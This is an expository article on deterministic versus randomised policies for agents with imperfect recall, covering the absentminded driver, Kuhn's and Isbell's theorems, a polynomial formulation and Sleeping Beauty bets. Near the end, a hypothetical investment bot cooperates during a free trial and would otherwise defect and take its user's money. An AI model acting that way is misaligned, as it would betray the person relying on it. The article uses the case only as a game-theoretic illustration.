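# Deterministic and randomised policies for agents with imperfect recall

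## The question and the terms needed to state it

An agent has imperfect recall when it loses information it once had. It may forget what it saw or did, and in some problems it cannot tell whether it has already faced its current choice. An agent with imperfect recall can sometimes do better by choosing at random than by following any deterministic policy. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) points out that randomising never gives this advantage to an agent that forgets nothing and has no opponent.

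The standard example is the absentminded driver, from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar plans his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel at the end of the road, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he comes to one he will not remember whether he has already passed another.

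In the bar, he can only decide what to do "at an exit". If he decides to leave the highway, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0. If he decides to continue, he passes both exits, ends up at the motel and gets 1. To get home and receive 4, he would have to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, but a rule that fixes a single action for both exits can't do this. The best such rule is therefore to continue.

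He does better if he tosses a fair coin at each exit and leaves on heads. He then ends up in the disastrous area half the time, gets home a quarter of the time, and reaches the motel a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of 4/4 + 1/4 = 1.25. A suitably biased coin raises this to 4/3. Somewhat oddly, a plan with an even chance of disaster beats a plan with none, given these payoffs.

### Trees, information sets and recall

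The usual model for such problems is a decision tree, which starts at a root and branches at each node until it reaches an end point. Each end point has a number, the agent's utility if events finish there. At some nodes, called decision points, the agent chooses the branch. At the others, called chance moves, the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. A path from the root to an end point is one possible course of events. The driver's tree has two decision points, three end points and no chance moves.

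An information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart, so it must follow the same rule at all of them. The driver's two exits, for example, form one information set. Every point in the set must offer the same actions, because otherwise the agent could tell the points apart by the actions available. The agent knows the whole tree, including which points it will confuse, and can form beliefs about which of them it has reached.

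An agent may be unable to tell two decision points apart without having forgotten anything. Someone who bets on a face-down card, for example, never knew which card it was. To distinguish such cases from forgetting, Piccione and Rubinstein define the agent's experience at a decision point as the sequence of information sets it has come through and actions it has taken on the way there. The agent has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set come with the same experience, and imperfect recall otherwise. By this definition the gambler has perfect recall but the driver does not, because his two exits share an information set even though his experience is "an exit" at the first and "an exit, continued, an exit" at the second. The condition goes back to the game theorist Harold Kuhn. *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, by Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, quotes his explanation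 that a player may remember "everything he knew at previous moves and all of his choices".

The driver has a special kind of imperfect recall called absentmindedness, in which one course of events passes through the same information set more than once. Many cases of forgetting do not involve absentmindedness. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a small tree in which an agent chooses left or right, forgets which it chose, and then chooses left or right again. The payoff is 1 for two lefts, 2 for two rights and 0 for a mismatch. The agent forgets its first choice but always knows which step it is at, so no course of events visits either information set twice. An agent can also forget something it observed, such as the result of an early chance move that it needs later, without losing track of which step it has reached.

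Nothing here depends on the psychology of memory. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older reading, due to John Isbell, in which the agent is an organisation whose members share the same interests and act on different occasions. The organisation forgets in the sense that one member lacks what another knew. Tewolde and colleagues add computer programs that have to delete private data after using it, or that run as several copies which cannot communicate.

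The driver's problem cannot arise in Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's framework, which defines a choice as the set of final outcomes it leaves open. "Leave", taken as one choice covering both exits, contains the disastrous area and home. "Continue" contains home and the motel, because continuing at the first exit leaves both of those open. Home belongs to both choices, but options available at the same point should exclude each other, so the framework rules out absentmindedness. The driver's tree is still well defined in the ordinary model, which is built from nodes and branches, and most of the literature on the problem uses that model.

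### Three kinds of policy

A policy specifies what the agent does at every information set. Policies come in three kinds, which differ in whether and where randomisation occurs.

A deterministic policy, which game theorists call a pure strategy, fixes one action for each information set. The driver has two such policies. The agent in the left-right tree has four, since it has two actions at each of two information sets.

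An advance lottery (a mixed strategy) is one random draw, made before the start, that selects a deterministic policy for the whole problem. The driver could toss a coin in the bar to choose between always leaving and always continuing. This never gets him home, because neither policy does.

An independently randomised policy (a behavioural strategy) gives action probabilities for each information set, and the agent draws afresh at every visit. The driver follows such a policy if he tosses a coin at each exit. Because each toss is new, he can act differently at two exits that he cannot tell apart.

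The ex ante value of a policy is its expected utility as judged before the problem begins. To calculate it, multiply the utility of each end point by the probability of reaching it under the policy, then add the results. An ex ante optimal policy has the highest ex ante value of all allowed policies.

On this measure, an advance lottery is never better than the best policy it might select. If it selects policy *i* with probability λᵢ, and that policy has value Vᵢ, the lottery's value is the weighted average Σ λᵢVᵢ, which cannot exceed the largest Vᵢ. The driver's coin toss in the bar has value ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5, so he would do better to continue, which has value 1.

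Independent randomisation, such as the driver's coin at each exit, can do things that an advance lottery cannot, but the reverse is also true. In the left-right tree, a lottery between "left both times" and "right both times" never produces a mismatch. If the agent instead randomises independently, going left with probability *p* at the first step and *q* at the second, a mismatch has probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is zero only if *p* and *q* are both 0 or both 1, in which case the agent's choices are no longer random. The lottery requires the agent to know at the second step which policy was drawn. Tewolde and colleagues leave advance lotteries out of their analysis because this amounts to a form of memory. They also show that such a lottery can be valuable against an opponent, such as a goalkeeper trying to guess where a penalty kick will go. With a single agent and no opponent,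 the averaging argument shows that a lottery cannot do better than the best policy in it.

### When does the best deterministic policy lose nothing?

The driver's best policy therefore depends on which policies he may use. If he may use only deterministic ones, the best is to always continue, which is worth 1. Also allowing advance lotteries does not change that value. Allowing independent randomisation raises it, and "always continue" is no longer optimal, even though the road and his memory are the same.

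Whether to allow the coin is a modelling choice. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) list four things that the standard tree leaves unspecified and that make no difference under perfect recall. One is whether the decision maker can use random devices. Some critics had suggested that the case without randomisation was not very interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein disagreed, arguing that rationality is always relative to a given set of alternatives, which may not include a random device. That seems right, since a driver with no coin still has to choose, and it makes sense to ask what he should do. Their original paper also rules out external memory aids, such as a note on the dashboard, which would change the problem in a different way.

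For a given tree, with its payoffs and chance probabilities, let D be the highest ex ante value of any deterministic policy and R the highest ex ante value of any independently randomised policy. R is never below D, because a deterministic policy is an independently randomised policy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. The difference R − D is the randomisation gap. The question is when the gap is zero and, when it is positive, how large it can be and what an agent confined to deterministic policies should do.

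The gap is 4/3 − 1 = 1/3 for the driver and zero in the left-right tree, where "right both times" already yields 2, the highest payoff at any end point. The gap depends on payoffs as well as memory. If the motel were worth 5 instead of 1, always continuing would yield the highest payoff in the driver's tree, so he would gain nothing by randomising, however poor his memory.

The question also arises outside the highway example. In the 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues, a company runs a recommendation system on many people's phones, and for a day the phones cannot communicate with the company. The company wants to find out what people like. Under a deterministic policy, every phone shows the same content, so the company learns very little. If each phone picks at random, the content varies between phones even though they all follow the same rule.

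In 1953 Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall and proved that advance lotteries and independent randomisation are equivalent only under perfect recall. In 1957 Isbell asked when random choice can strictly beat deterministic choice. The subject then received little attention until Piccione and Rubinstein's paper, which *Games and Economic Behavior* published in 1997 with a symposium of replies. In one reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) denied that Piccione and Rubinstein's example contains any paradox.

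### Judging an act from within

So far, the agent has compared whole policies at the bar, before anything has happened. It can also reconsider partway through, at an information set, whether to do what its policy prescribes there. Under imperfect recall, the agent can reach different conclusions at these two points.

Even when an agent has perfect memory, the gain from changing a choice can depend on whether it is calculated at the start or when the agent reaches that choice. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) show this with a version of the left-right tree in which the agent remembers its first move. Suppose its policy is to go left at the first step with some tiny probability ε, and to go right at the second step whatever happened at the first. If the agent finds itself on the left, switching to left again raises its payoff from 0 to 1. At the start, the same switch adds only ε to the expected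 payoff, because the agent reaches that point with probability ε. The switch is an improvement in both calculations, which differ only in scale.

To judge an act from within an information set, an agent with imperfect recall also needs a belief about which point of the set it is at. If it may visit the set more than once, it needs a view on how its current act bears on what it does at the other visits. Causal and evidential decision theory differ on this last question.

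Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause, holding the agent's other choices fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the theory takes the dependence of outcomes on options "to be causal rather than merely evidential". Suppose the driver plans always to leave the highway, but on reaching an exit he considers continuing. He must be at the first exit, since his policy would never take him to the second. Continuing now does not cause him to act differently later, so under CDT he should expect that if he continues, he will leave at the second exit as planned and get home, with a payoff of 4. No deterministic policy he could have chosen in the bar produces this sequence, because he would have to act differently at two points in the same information set.

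Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by what to expect given that it is done, including what it shows about the agent's other choices. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, describes the issue between the two theories as whether a strong correlation between an act and something desirable is reason enough to perform the act. If the driver continues at this exit, that is evidence that he continues at every exit he comes to, because he is the same person in what looks to him like the same situation. So according to EDT, he should expect to reach the motel if he continues, for a payoff of 1. Both theories favour continuing over following his policy, which would give him 0, but they differ on where continuing would take him. They would not differ in the left-right tree, because each choice there comes up only once.

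## Writing a policy's value as a formula, and the case where deterministic choice always suffices

The driver's best policy follows from a short calculation. Let *c* be the probability that he continues at an exit. He then ends up in the disastrous area with probability 1 − c, gets home with probability c(1 − c), and reaches the motel with probability c². Multiplying each probability by its payoff and adding the results gives

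V(c) = 0 × (1 − c) + 4 × c(1 − c) + 1 × c² = 4c − 3c².

This curve rises until c = 2/3, where its slope, 4 − 6c, is zero, then falls. So the driver should continue with probability 2/3 and leave with probability 1/3, which gives the value of 4/3 stated earlier. His two deterministic policies are the ends of the curve, c = 0 and c = 1.

### From a tree to a polynomial

The same procedure works for any tree. For each end point, multiply the probabilities of all the branches on the path that leads there. Some of those branches are chance moves, with probabilities that come with the tree. The rest are the agent's own actions, with probabilities that come from its policy. Multiply the product by the payoff at the end point, then add up over all end points. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, keep the two kinds of factor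 apart, which for a single agent gives

V(b) = Σ u(z) × C(z) × b(z).

The sum is over the end points z, where u(z) is the payoff at z, C(z) is the product of the chance probabilities on the path to z, and b(z) is the product of the agent's action probabilities on that path under policy b.

Since u(z) and C(z) are fixed numbers, V is a polynomial in the action probabilities, meaning a sum of terms that are each a number times a product of those probabilities. Its degree is the largest number of probabilities multiplied together in any one term. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) point out that the degree of V is at most the largest number of decisions the agent might have to make on one path, which is two for the driver.

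At each information set, the probabilities of the available actions must be zero or more and add up to 1. The set of all lists of probabilities that meet these conditions is a simplex, which is a line segment for two actions and a triangle for three. A policy consists of one point from each information set's simplex, so the space of all independently randomised policies is a product of simplices. Its corners are the deterministic policies, because at a corner every information set has one action with probability 1. Randomising therefore helps exactly when no corner reaches the polynomial's highest value.

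### From a polynomial back to a tree

Every tree gives a polynomial and, less obviously, every polynomial comes from some tree. Gimbert and colleagues prove the second claim with a construction that can be done by hand. A chance move at the root picks one of the polynomial's terms, each with equal probability. Below it, the agent meets one decision point for every occurrence of a variable in that term, and all the points for the same variable form one information set. At each point, one action leads towards the term's end point and the other ends the problem with a payoff of 0.

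Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, draw the resulting tree for the polynomial 2x²y − 3xyz, where x, y and z each lie between 0 and 1. Chance picks one of two branches, one for each term, with probability ½. The agent faces information set x twice and then y on the first branch, and x, y and z once each on the second. If it goes left every time, it gets 4 on the first branch and −6 on the second. These payoffs are the coefficients 2 and −3, doubled to cancel the ½ from the chance move. When x, y and z are the probabilities of going left, the first branch contributes ½ × 4 × x²y = 2x²y and the second contributes −3xyz, which add up to the original polynomial. If a variable lies in a larger simplex, its decision points have one action for each corner.

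So finding an ex ante optimal independently randomised policy for an arbitrary tree is equivalent to maximising an arbitrary polynomial over a product of simplices. In *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) call the step from trees to polynomials a folklore result. They say that earlier researchers used the link mostly to prove that these problems are computationally hard, while they themselves use it to apply existing methods for maximising polynomials.

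The equivalence concerns only ex ante value, and two quite different trees can have the same polynomial. The 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues gives two versions of the construction. In one, the problem ends as soon as the agent takes a wrong action. In the other, the agent keeps making choices to the end of the branch, although nothing it does after a wrong action can earn it anything. For the polynomial x², the agent in the first version visits its information set 1 + x times on average, since it gets a second visit only if it went left on the first. In the second version it always makes two visits. Every policy has the same value in both trees, so an agent planning in advance has no reason to distinguish them. The difference may well matter to an agent that wants to work out partway through which visit it is on.

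### How absentmindedness appears in the formula

A term in the formula has one factor for each decision on the path. If the path goes through an information set twice, the term has two factors from that set. They can be the same probability, as in the c² for the driver's motel, or the probabilities of two different actions, as in the c(1 − c) for his home. Either way, the term has degree two in that set's probabilities.

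The polynomial's degree rises with the number of times the agent can visit an information set. The 2026 paper by Tewolde and colleagues has an example in which the agent passes through one information set up to three times. It gets 10 for continuing twice and then leaving, 1 for continuing three times, and nothing otherwise. If it continues with probability c at each visit, the policy's value is the degree-three polynomial 10c²(1 − c) + c³. The best deterministic policy is always to continue, which is worth 1, but continuing with probability 20/27, or about 0.74, is worth about 1.83.

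The running example in the 2023 paper has two information sets. At the first the agent chooses among L, C and R, and at the second between X and Y. Writing P(L) for the probability of L, and so on, the value is

V = 5 × P(L) × P(R) × P(X) + P(R) × P(Y).

The first term contains both P(L) and P(R), which belong to the same set, so some path goes through that set twice even though no probability is squared. A deterministic policy cannot make both positive, so the most it can get is 1, by choosing R and Y. An agent that chooses X and tosses a fair coin between L and R gets 5 × ½ × ½ = 1.25.

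The terms need to be checked before they are simplified, because those that reflect absentmindedness sometimes cancel. If the driver's motel were worth 4, the same as home, his formula would be 4c(1 − c) + 4c², which simplifies to 4c. His memory would be as bad as before, but he would no longer need to know which exit he was at, and he should always continue.

### Why a deterministic policy is enough without absentmindedness

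If no path enters any information set more than once, some deterministic policy is ex ante optimal, no matter what else the agent forgets. Piccione and Rubinstein give a proof for completeness but credit the result to Isbell's 1957 paper.

The proof changes a policy one information set at a time. Choose a set and hold the policy fixed everywhere else. Some paths never enter the set, and together they contribute some constant amount K to the value. Every other path enters the set exactly once and takes one action there. Group these paths by the action they take. The group for action *i*, which has probability pᵢ, contributes pᵢ × Gᵢ, where Gᵢ is the sum over the group's end points of the payoff times all the other probabilities on the path. Since no path enters the set a second time, none of those other probabilities belongs to this set. The value is therefore

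V = K + p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ,

which is linear in this set's probabilities. The probabilities add up to 1, so the part after K is a weighted average of the G's and cannot exceed the largest of them. If the agent gives probability 1 to an action with the largest G, the value rises or stays the same.

We then repeat this step at another information set, keeping the change at the first. K and the G's change because they depend on what the agent does elsewhere, but the reasoning still applies. After one pass through all the sets, the agent has a deterministic policy worth at least as much as the original. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so one of them is the best, and no independently randomised policy can be worth more. Therefore R = D, and the randomisation gap is zero.

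The argument fails for the driver because the path to the motel enters his information set twice. After one factor of *c* is taken out, another remains, so the "G" for continuing still depends on *c*, the probability he is adjusting. His value is therefore not linear in *c* and can peak somewhere between 0 and 1.

Because the proof treats one information set at a time, it also applies to trees where only some sets involve absentmindedness. In such a tree, the agent can still choose deterministically at any information set that no path enters twice, without lowering the policy's value. In the example with the actions L, C, R, X and Y, for instance, the best policy randomises at the first set and picks X for certain at the second.

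Randomising does no harm when the actions being mixed tie for the largest G at their set. In a tree without absentmindedness, an optimal policy mixes only such actions, because otherwise the agent could do better by dropping any action with a smaller G. The agent can therefore replace each mixture with any one of its actions, one set at a time, without losing value.

Piccione and Rubinstein also prove a converse, that any tree with absentmindedness can be given payoffs that make randomising strictly better. One way is to choose a path that goes through some information set twice and takes different actions on the two visits, then assign a payoff of 1 to the end of that path and 0 everywhere else. No deterministic policy can follow the path, so all deterministic policies are worth 0, while any policy that gives every action positive probability is worth more than 0. The smallest case is an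 example from Gimbert and colleagues, in which an agent faces the same choice twice and gets 1 only if it takes action *a* first and *b* second. If the agent takes *a* with probability x, the policy's value is x(1 − x), which reaches its maximum of ¼ at x = ½.

So randomising can be worthwhile only in trees with absentmindedness, and even then only for some payoffs. The tree for 2x²y − 3xyz has absentmindedness, since one of its paths passes through information set x twice, but the polynomial still reaches its maximum of 2 at a corner, where x and y are 1 and z is 0.

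### An example with forgetting but no absentmindedness

Take the left-right tree again, writing L and R for the first choice and l and r for the second, with slightly different payoffs. The agent gets 2 for L followed by l, 3 for R followed by r, and 0 for anything else. Let *p* be the probability of L and *q* the probability of l. Then

V = 2pq + 3(1 − p)(1 − q).

The formula contains the product *pq*, but *p* and *q* belong to different information sets, so the value is linear in each separately. The table compares the four deterministic policies with two ways of randomising.

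| Policy | Value |
| --- | --- |
| L, then l | 2 |
| L, then r | 0 |
| R, then l | 0 |
| R, then r | 3 |
| A fair coin at each step | 1.25 |
| One fair coin before the start, choosing between Ll and Rr | 2.5 |

The best policy is the deterministic policy Rr, as expected from the theorem. If the agent flips a fair coin at each step, the four combinations are equally likely, so its expected payoff is (2 + 0 + 0 + 3)/4 = 1.25. Its two choices don't match half the time, and it then gets 0. The advance lottery avoids these mismatches and has an expected payoff of 2.5, which is still less than the 3 from Rr.

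The proof's procedure also works here. If the agent starts with a fair coin at each step, then at the first information set L has a G of 2q = 1 and R has a G of 3(1 − q) = 1.5, so the agent switches to R. At the second, l is then worth 0 and r is worth 3, so it switches to r and arrives at Rr. Other starting points can lead to a worse result. If p and q are both 0.7, the starting policy is still worth 1.25, but L has a G of 1.4 and R only 0.9. The agent switches to L, then to l, and arrives at Ll, which is worth 2. This improves on 1.25, but the proof guarantees no more than that. To find the best deterministic policy, the agent has to compare deterministic policies with each other, because changing one step at a time from Ll to Rr means passing through Lr or Rl, both worth 0.

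The agent loses nothing by forgetting in this example, since 3 is the highest payoff in the tree. It also loses nothing in any other tree without absentmindedness or chance moves. The path to the best end point enters each information set at most once, so a deterministic policy can prescribe the path's action at every set along it, and the agent will reach that end point for certain. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) proves that when a single agent plays optimally, absentmindedness and chance moves account for everything it loses through imperfect recall.

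With chance moves, forgetting can greatly reduce an agent's value even where randomising doesn't help. Suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, forgets it, and then has to name it for a prize of 1. If it says "heads" with probability *q*, its value is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½ for every *q*, so the randomisation gap is zero. If it remembered the result, its value would be 1. The gap measures only what the agent could gain by choosing at random with the memory it has, so it doesn't include the ½ lost to forgetting.

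### Advance lotteries and Kuhn's theorem

The earlier averaging argument for advance lotteries did not depend on what the agent remembers, so the best advance lottery is worth D in every tree, with or without absentmindedness.

An agent could also combine the two kinds of randomisation by using a lottery before the start to choose an independently randomised policy. This gives a single agent no advantage, because the value is an average of the values of independently randomised policies and so cannot exceed R.

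Advance lotteries are useless to the driver, even though a coin at each exit is very useful. This difference would disappear under perfect recall. By Kuhn's theorem, an agent with perfect recall can replace any advance lottery with an independently randomised policy that gives each end point the same probability as the lottery does, and vice versa.

To turn a lottery into an independently randomised policy, we set the action probabilities at each information set using only the deterministic policies in the lottery that prescribe the actions leading there. An action's probability is the share of those policies, weighted by their probability in the lottery, that prescribe it at this set. Under perfect recall, every point in the set follows the same earlier actions, so each action has one such share for the whole set. In the left-right tree, the two points at the second step are in the same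 information set but follow different first actions. In the lottery between Ll and Rr, the share of policies that prescribe l is 1 among those that start with L and 0 among those that start with R, but the agent must use the same probability at both points. Using the overall share, ½, gives the fair coin at each step, and the value drops from 2.5 to 1.25.

The lottery does better because at the second step the agent still remembers the result of the draw. A 1994 Virginia Tech dissertation, *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games*, argues more generally that when perfect recall fails, a plan may contain information beyond what the information sets describe, and that advance lotteries contain a type of this information that independently randomised policies lack.

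The opposite translation is easier. An independently randomised policy becomes an advance lottery if the agent tosses all its coins, one for each information set, before the start. The list of results is a deterministic policy. As long as no path enters an information set twice, it makes no difference whether the agent tosses the coin for a set on arrival or beforehand. This works for the left-right tree even though the agent forgets. Tossing a fair coin at each step of that tree is equivalent to a lottery that gives each of the four deterministic policies a probability of ¼.

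This gives a second proof of Isbell's result. Without absentmindedness, every independently randomised policy is equivalent to an advance lottery, and no advance lottery beats the best deterministic policy in it. The driver cannot toss his coins in advance, because a single toss in the bar never gets him home, and with two tosses he would have to know at each exit which one to use.

Kuhn's theorem can therefore fail in either direction. Forgetting an earlier action, even without absentmindedness, is enough to make some lotteries impossible to reproduce by independent choices. Absentmindedness also makes some independently randomised policies impossible to reproduce by a lottery, and only this second failure can create a randomisation gap for a single agent. Section 1's result that an agent with perfect recall and no opponent never gains by randomising is a special case, because perfect recall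 rules out absentmindedness. On a second visit to an information set, the agent would remember a longer experience than on the first, so it could tell the two visits apart.

### What the result assumes

Both proofs assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so that a policy's value is a sum of payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Some preferences do not have this form. A parent with one toy and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the toy to either child outright, because the coin toss is fair to both. For this parent, a lottery between two policies can be better than either policy alone, so the averaging argument does not apply.

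They also assume a single decision maker, with no opponent seeking a best reply. An opponent with a fixed policy is allowed, since the probabilities of its actions enter the formula just as chance probabilities do. Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues (2016) use this fact in *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall*. If neither player is absentminded, then whatever policy one player follows, at least one of the other's best replies is deterministic.

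A deterministic choice may not be enough if the agent wants to guarantee itself as much as possible against any reply. Suppose it hides a coin under one of two cups, and an opponent takes the coin by pointing to the cup that hides it. If the agent uses the left cup with probability *p*, it keeps the coin with probability 1 − *p* when the opponent points left and with probability *p* when the opponent points right. Both probabilities are linear in *p*, but the agent can guarantee only the smaller of the two, which is highest at *p* = ½. So it should randomise, although it hides the coin only once and forgets nothing.

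Koller and Megiddo (1992) showed that a player with imperfect recall may need irrational probabilities to secure the highest expected payoff it can guarantee against an opponent. Gimbert and colleagues found that the value of a two-player game can be irrational even without absentmindedness. A single agent without absentmindedness always has a deterministic best policy, so if all the payoffs and chance probabilities are rational, the value of that policy is too.

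Finally, the chance probabilities and payoffs must not depend on the agent's policy. If someone predicts how the agent will randomise and acts on the prediction, the coefficients in the formula depend on the agent's probabilities. The value may then be curved even when no path enters an information set twice.

Reactions of this kind can also make a good memory a disadvantage. Berker and colleagues imagine that Alice is considering investing a little money through a bot called Bobble, which comes with a free trial. If Bobble defects during the trial, the game ends and Alice receives a small compensation. If it defects afterwards, it takes her money. A Bobble that cannot remember whether the trial is over does best to cooperate throughout, because an attempt to defect would probably come during the trial. Alice can predict this, so she trusts it and both profit. If Bobble had perfect recall,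 it would cooperate in the trial and defect afterwards. Alice would foresee this and decline to use it, leaving both worse off. An agent on its own cannot lose by remembering more, provided it chooses its policy optimally, because it can always ignore what it remembers.

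## Testing problems in which the same situation can recur unnoticed

Absentmindedness makes it possible for an agent to gain by randomising, but whether the agent does gain depends on the payoffs and chance probabilities. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) proves that the same possibility arises in influence diagrams, which represent a decision problem as a network of chance, decision and utility variables instead of a tree. In both representations, one has to check the payoffs and probabilities, and it makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work.

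### Narrowing the problem down

The first step is to count how many times a single path can visit each information set. The 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues defines a set's degree of absentmindedness as the largest number of its decision points that lie on one path. The driver's set has degree two. An agent can choose deterministically at any set of degree one without losing value, so only sets of higher degree need further testing. One can try each combination of actions at the degree-one sets and study the choices that remain at the others.

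Piccione and Rubinstein have an example with two information sets where this works well. If the agent goes left with probability α at the first set and β at the second, the value is

α²β + 3α(1 − α)(1 − β).

No term contains two factors from the second set, so we need only try β = 1 and β = 0. With β = 1 the value is α², which has a maximum of 1 at α = 1. With β = 0 it is 3α(1 − α), which has a maximum of ¾ at α = ½. The best policy is therefore to go left everywhere, which requires no randomisation. If the agent had to go right at the second set, it would do best to toss a fair coin at the first, because either deterministic choice there would give it 0.

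Another quick check is to calculate what the agent could get with perfect recall, which is never less than the value of its best independently randomised policy. If some deterministic policy achieves the perfect-recall value, the randomisation gap is zero. This happens, for instance, when the motel is worth more than home.

### The driver with other payoffs

To see how the driver's gain from randomising depends on his payoffs, let them be *a* at the first exit, *b* at the second and *c* for driving on to the end, and let *p* be the probability that he continues. (In the last section, *c* was that probability.) The value is

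V(p) = a(1 − p) + bp(1 − p) + cp².

We can imagine that the driver tosses a coin for the second exit even if he has already left at the first. Both tosses come up "leave" with probability (1 − p)², and he gets *a*. Both come up "continue" with probability p², and he gets *c*. He gets one of each with probability 2p(1 − p), and the two orders are equally likely. "Continue, leave" gives him *b* and "leave, continue" gives him *a*, so his average payoff when the tosses differ is (a + b)/2.

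*V* is therefore a weighted average of *a*, (*a* + *b*)/2 and *c*. If (*a* + *b*)/2 is no greater than the larger of *a* and *c*, then neither is *V*, so the driver can do at least as well with a deterministic policy. If (*a* + *b*)/2 is greater than both, he gains by randomising slightly. A small probability of departing from his better deterministic policy shifts some weight from that policy's payoff to (*a* + *b*)/2, and he very rarely departs twice on the same drive.

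So randomising is strictly better exactly when *b* is greater than both *a* and 2c − a. The best probability of continuing is then (b − a)/(2(b − c)), and the value is a + (b − a)²/(4(b − c)). The table applies these formulas to several sets of payoffs. All rows except the first are illustrations.

| First exit, second exit, driving on | Best *p* | Value of best policy | Best deterministic value |
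| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 4, 1 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 1 |
| 0, 4, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 4, 1.9 | 0.952 | 1.905 | 1.9 |
| 0, 4, 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 4, 1 | 0.167 | 3.083 | 3 |
| 5, 4, 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With payoffs of 0, 4 and 3, the driver should always continue, although this means he never gets the 4 for reaching home. If he instead leaves with a tiny probability ε at each exit, he loses 3 with probability ε at the first exit and gains 1 with probability just under ε at the second, so his expected payoff falls. As the motel's payoff decreases, the loss shrinks and the gain grows, and randomising becomes better than always continuing once the motel's payoff is below 2. Even then the improvement may be negligible, as in the third row, where a carefully biased coin adds about 0.005.

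When the first exit is worth 3, the driver's better deterministic policy is to leave, but he gains a little by sometimes continuing. So randomising can help even without the original story's disaster at the first exit. It helps because doing different things at the two exits, in a random order, is better on average than doing the same thing at both.

### A bet that Sleeping Beauty may face twice

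In some problems the agent faces the same choice repeatedly and still gains nothing by randomising. The best-known setting is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) uses to study decisions under imperfect recall. (A *de se* belief is a belief about oneself, such as what day it is now.) Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. All the wakings feel the same to her.

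To make this a decision problem, suppose that the experimenters offer her a bet at every waking. This version is an illustration. Each bet that she accepts wins her 1 if the coin landed tails and costs her 3 if it landed heads. Let *q* be the probability that she accepts at a waking. On heads her expected payoff is −3q. On tails she accepts twice with probability q² and exactly once with probability 2q(1 − q), so she expects

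2 × q² + 1 × 2q(1 − q) = 2q.

The squares cancel, and the value of the policy is

V(q) = ½ × (−3q) + ½ × 2q = −q/2.

This is a straight line, highest at q = 0, so Beauty should always refuse. Randomising would give her a value between 0, for always refusing, and −½, for always accepting. She doesn't need to randomise for any size of loss. If the loss on heads were 1, the value would be +q/2 and she should always accept. If it were 2, every policy would be worth 0.

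Philosophers disagree about how confident Beauty should be in heads when she wakes, but this calculation doesn't depend on the answer, because it uses only the probabilities on Sunday.

Other bets from the literature work the same way. Conitzer's lecture slides, *Sleeping Beauty and games of imperfect recall*, include the tree for a bet that pays 11 on heads and costs 10 per acceptance on tails. If Beauty accepts with probability *q*, its value is 5.5*q* − 10*q* = −4.5*q*, so she should refuse. In an example from Conitzer's 2015 paper, she chooses between Left and Right at each waking. Left pays 3 only on heads, and Right pays 2 only on tails. If *q* is now the probability of Left, the value is ½ × 3*q* + ½ × 2 × 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − *q*/2, so she should always choose Right.

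### Problems in which payoffs add up

Beauty's bets are what Conitzer calls additive games. A game is additive if it meets two conditions. First, chance alone determines how many times the agent wakes and what it knows at later wakings. Second, switching from one action to another at a given waking changes the total payoff by the same amount, whatever the agent does at its other wakings.

In an additive problem, each visit to an information set contributes separately to the payoff. We can find these contributions by choosing a default action for every visit and recording how much the total payoff changes if the agent takes a different action at only one visit. By the second condition, the changes from several such switches add up. The total payoff is therefore a term that depends on chance but not on the agent's actions, plus one number for each visit that depends only on what the agent does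 there.

For each action *i* at an information set, let Wᵢ be the sum of its contributions over all visits to the set, each multiplied by the chance probability that the visit happens. If the agent takes action *i* with probability pᵢ, the set adds

p₁W₁ + p₂W₂ + … + pₙWₙ

to the value of the policy. This is a weighted average of the W's, so the agent loses nothing by always taking an action with the largest W. It can do this at each information set separately, since no set's W's depend on what it does at the others. Improving one set at a time therefore always leads to the best policy, unlike in the left-right tree.

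In Beauty's bet on tails, for instance, refusing gives W = 0. Accepting gives W = ½ × (−3) + ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = −½, with one term for each possible waking. The second waking on tails adds a term to the sum, but W is still linear in the probability of accepting.

Changing how the payoffs combine brings the coin back. As an illustration, suppose that on tails Beauty wins 4 if she accepts exactly once and nothing otherwise, and on heads accepting costs her 1. She wakes at the same times as before and remembers no more. But now

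V(q) = ½ × 4 × 2q(1 − q) − ½q = 3.5q − 4q²,

which reaches about 0.77 at q ≈ 0.44. Her deterministic policies are worth 0 and −½. What accepting on Monday is worth to her now depends on what she does on Tuesday, so the problem violates the second condition.

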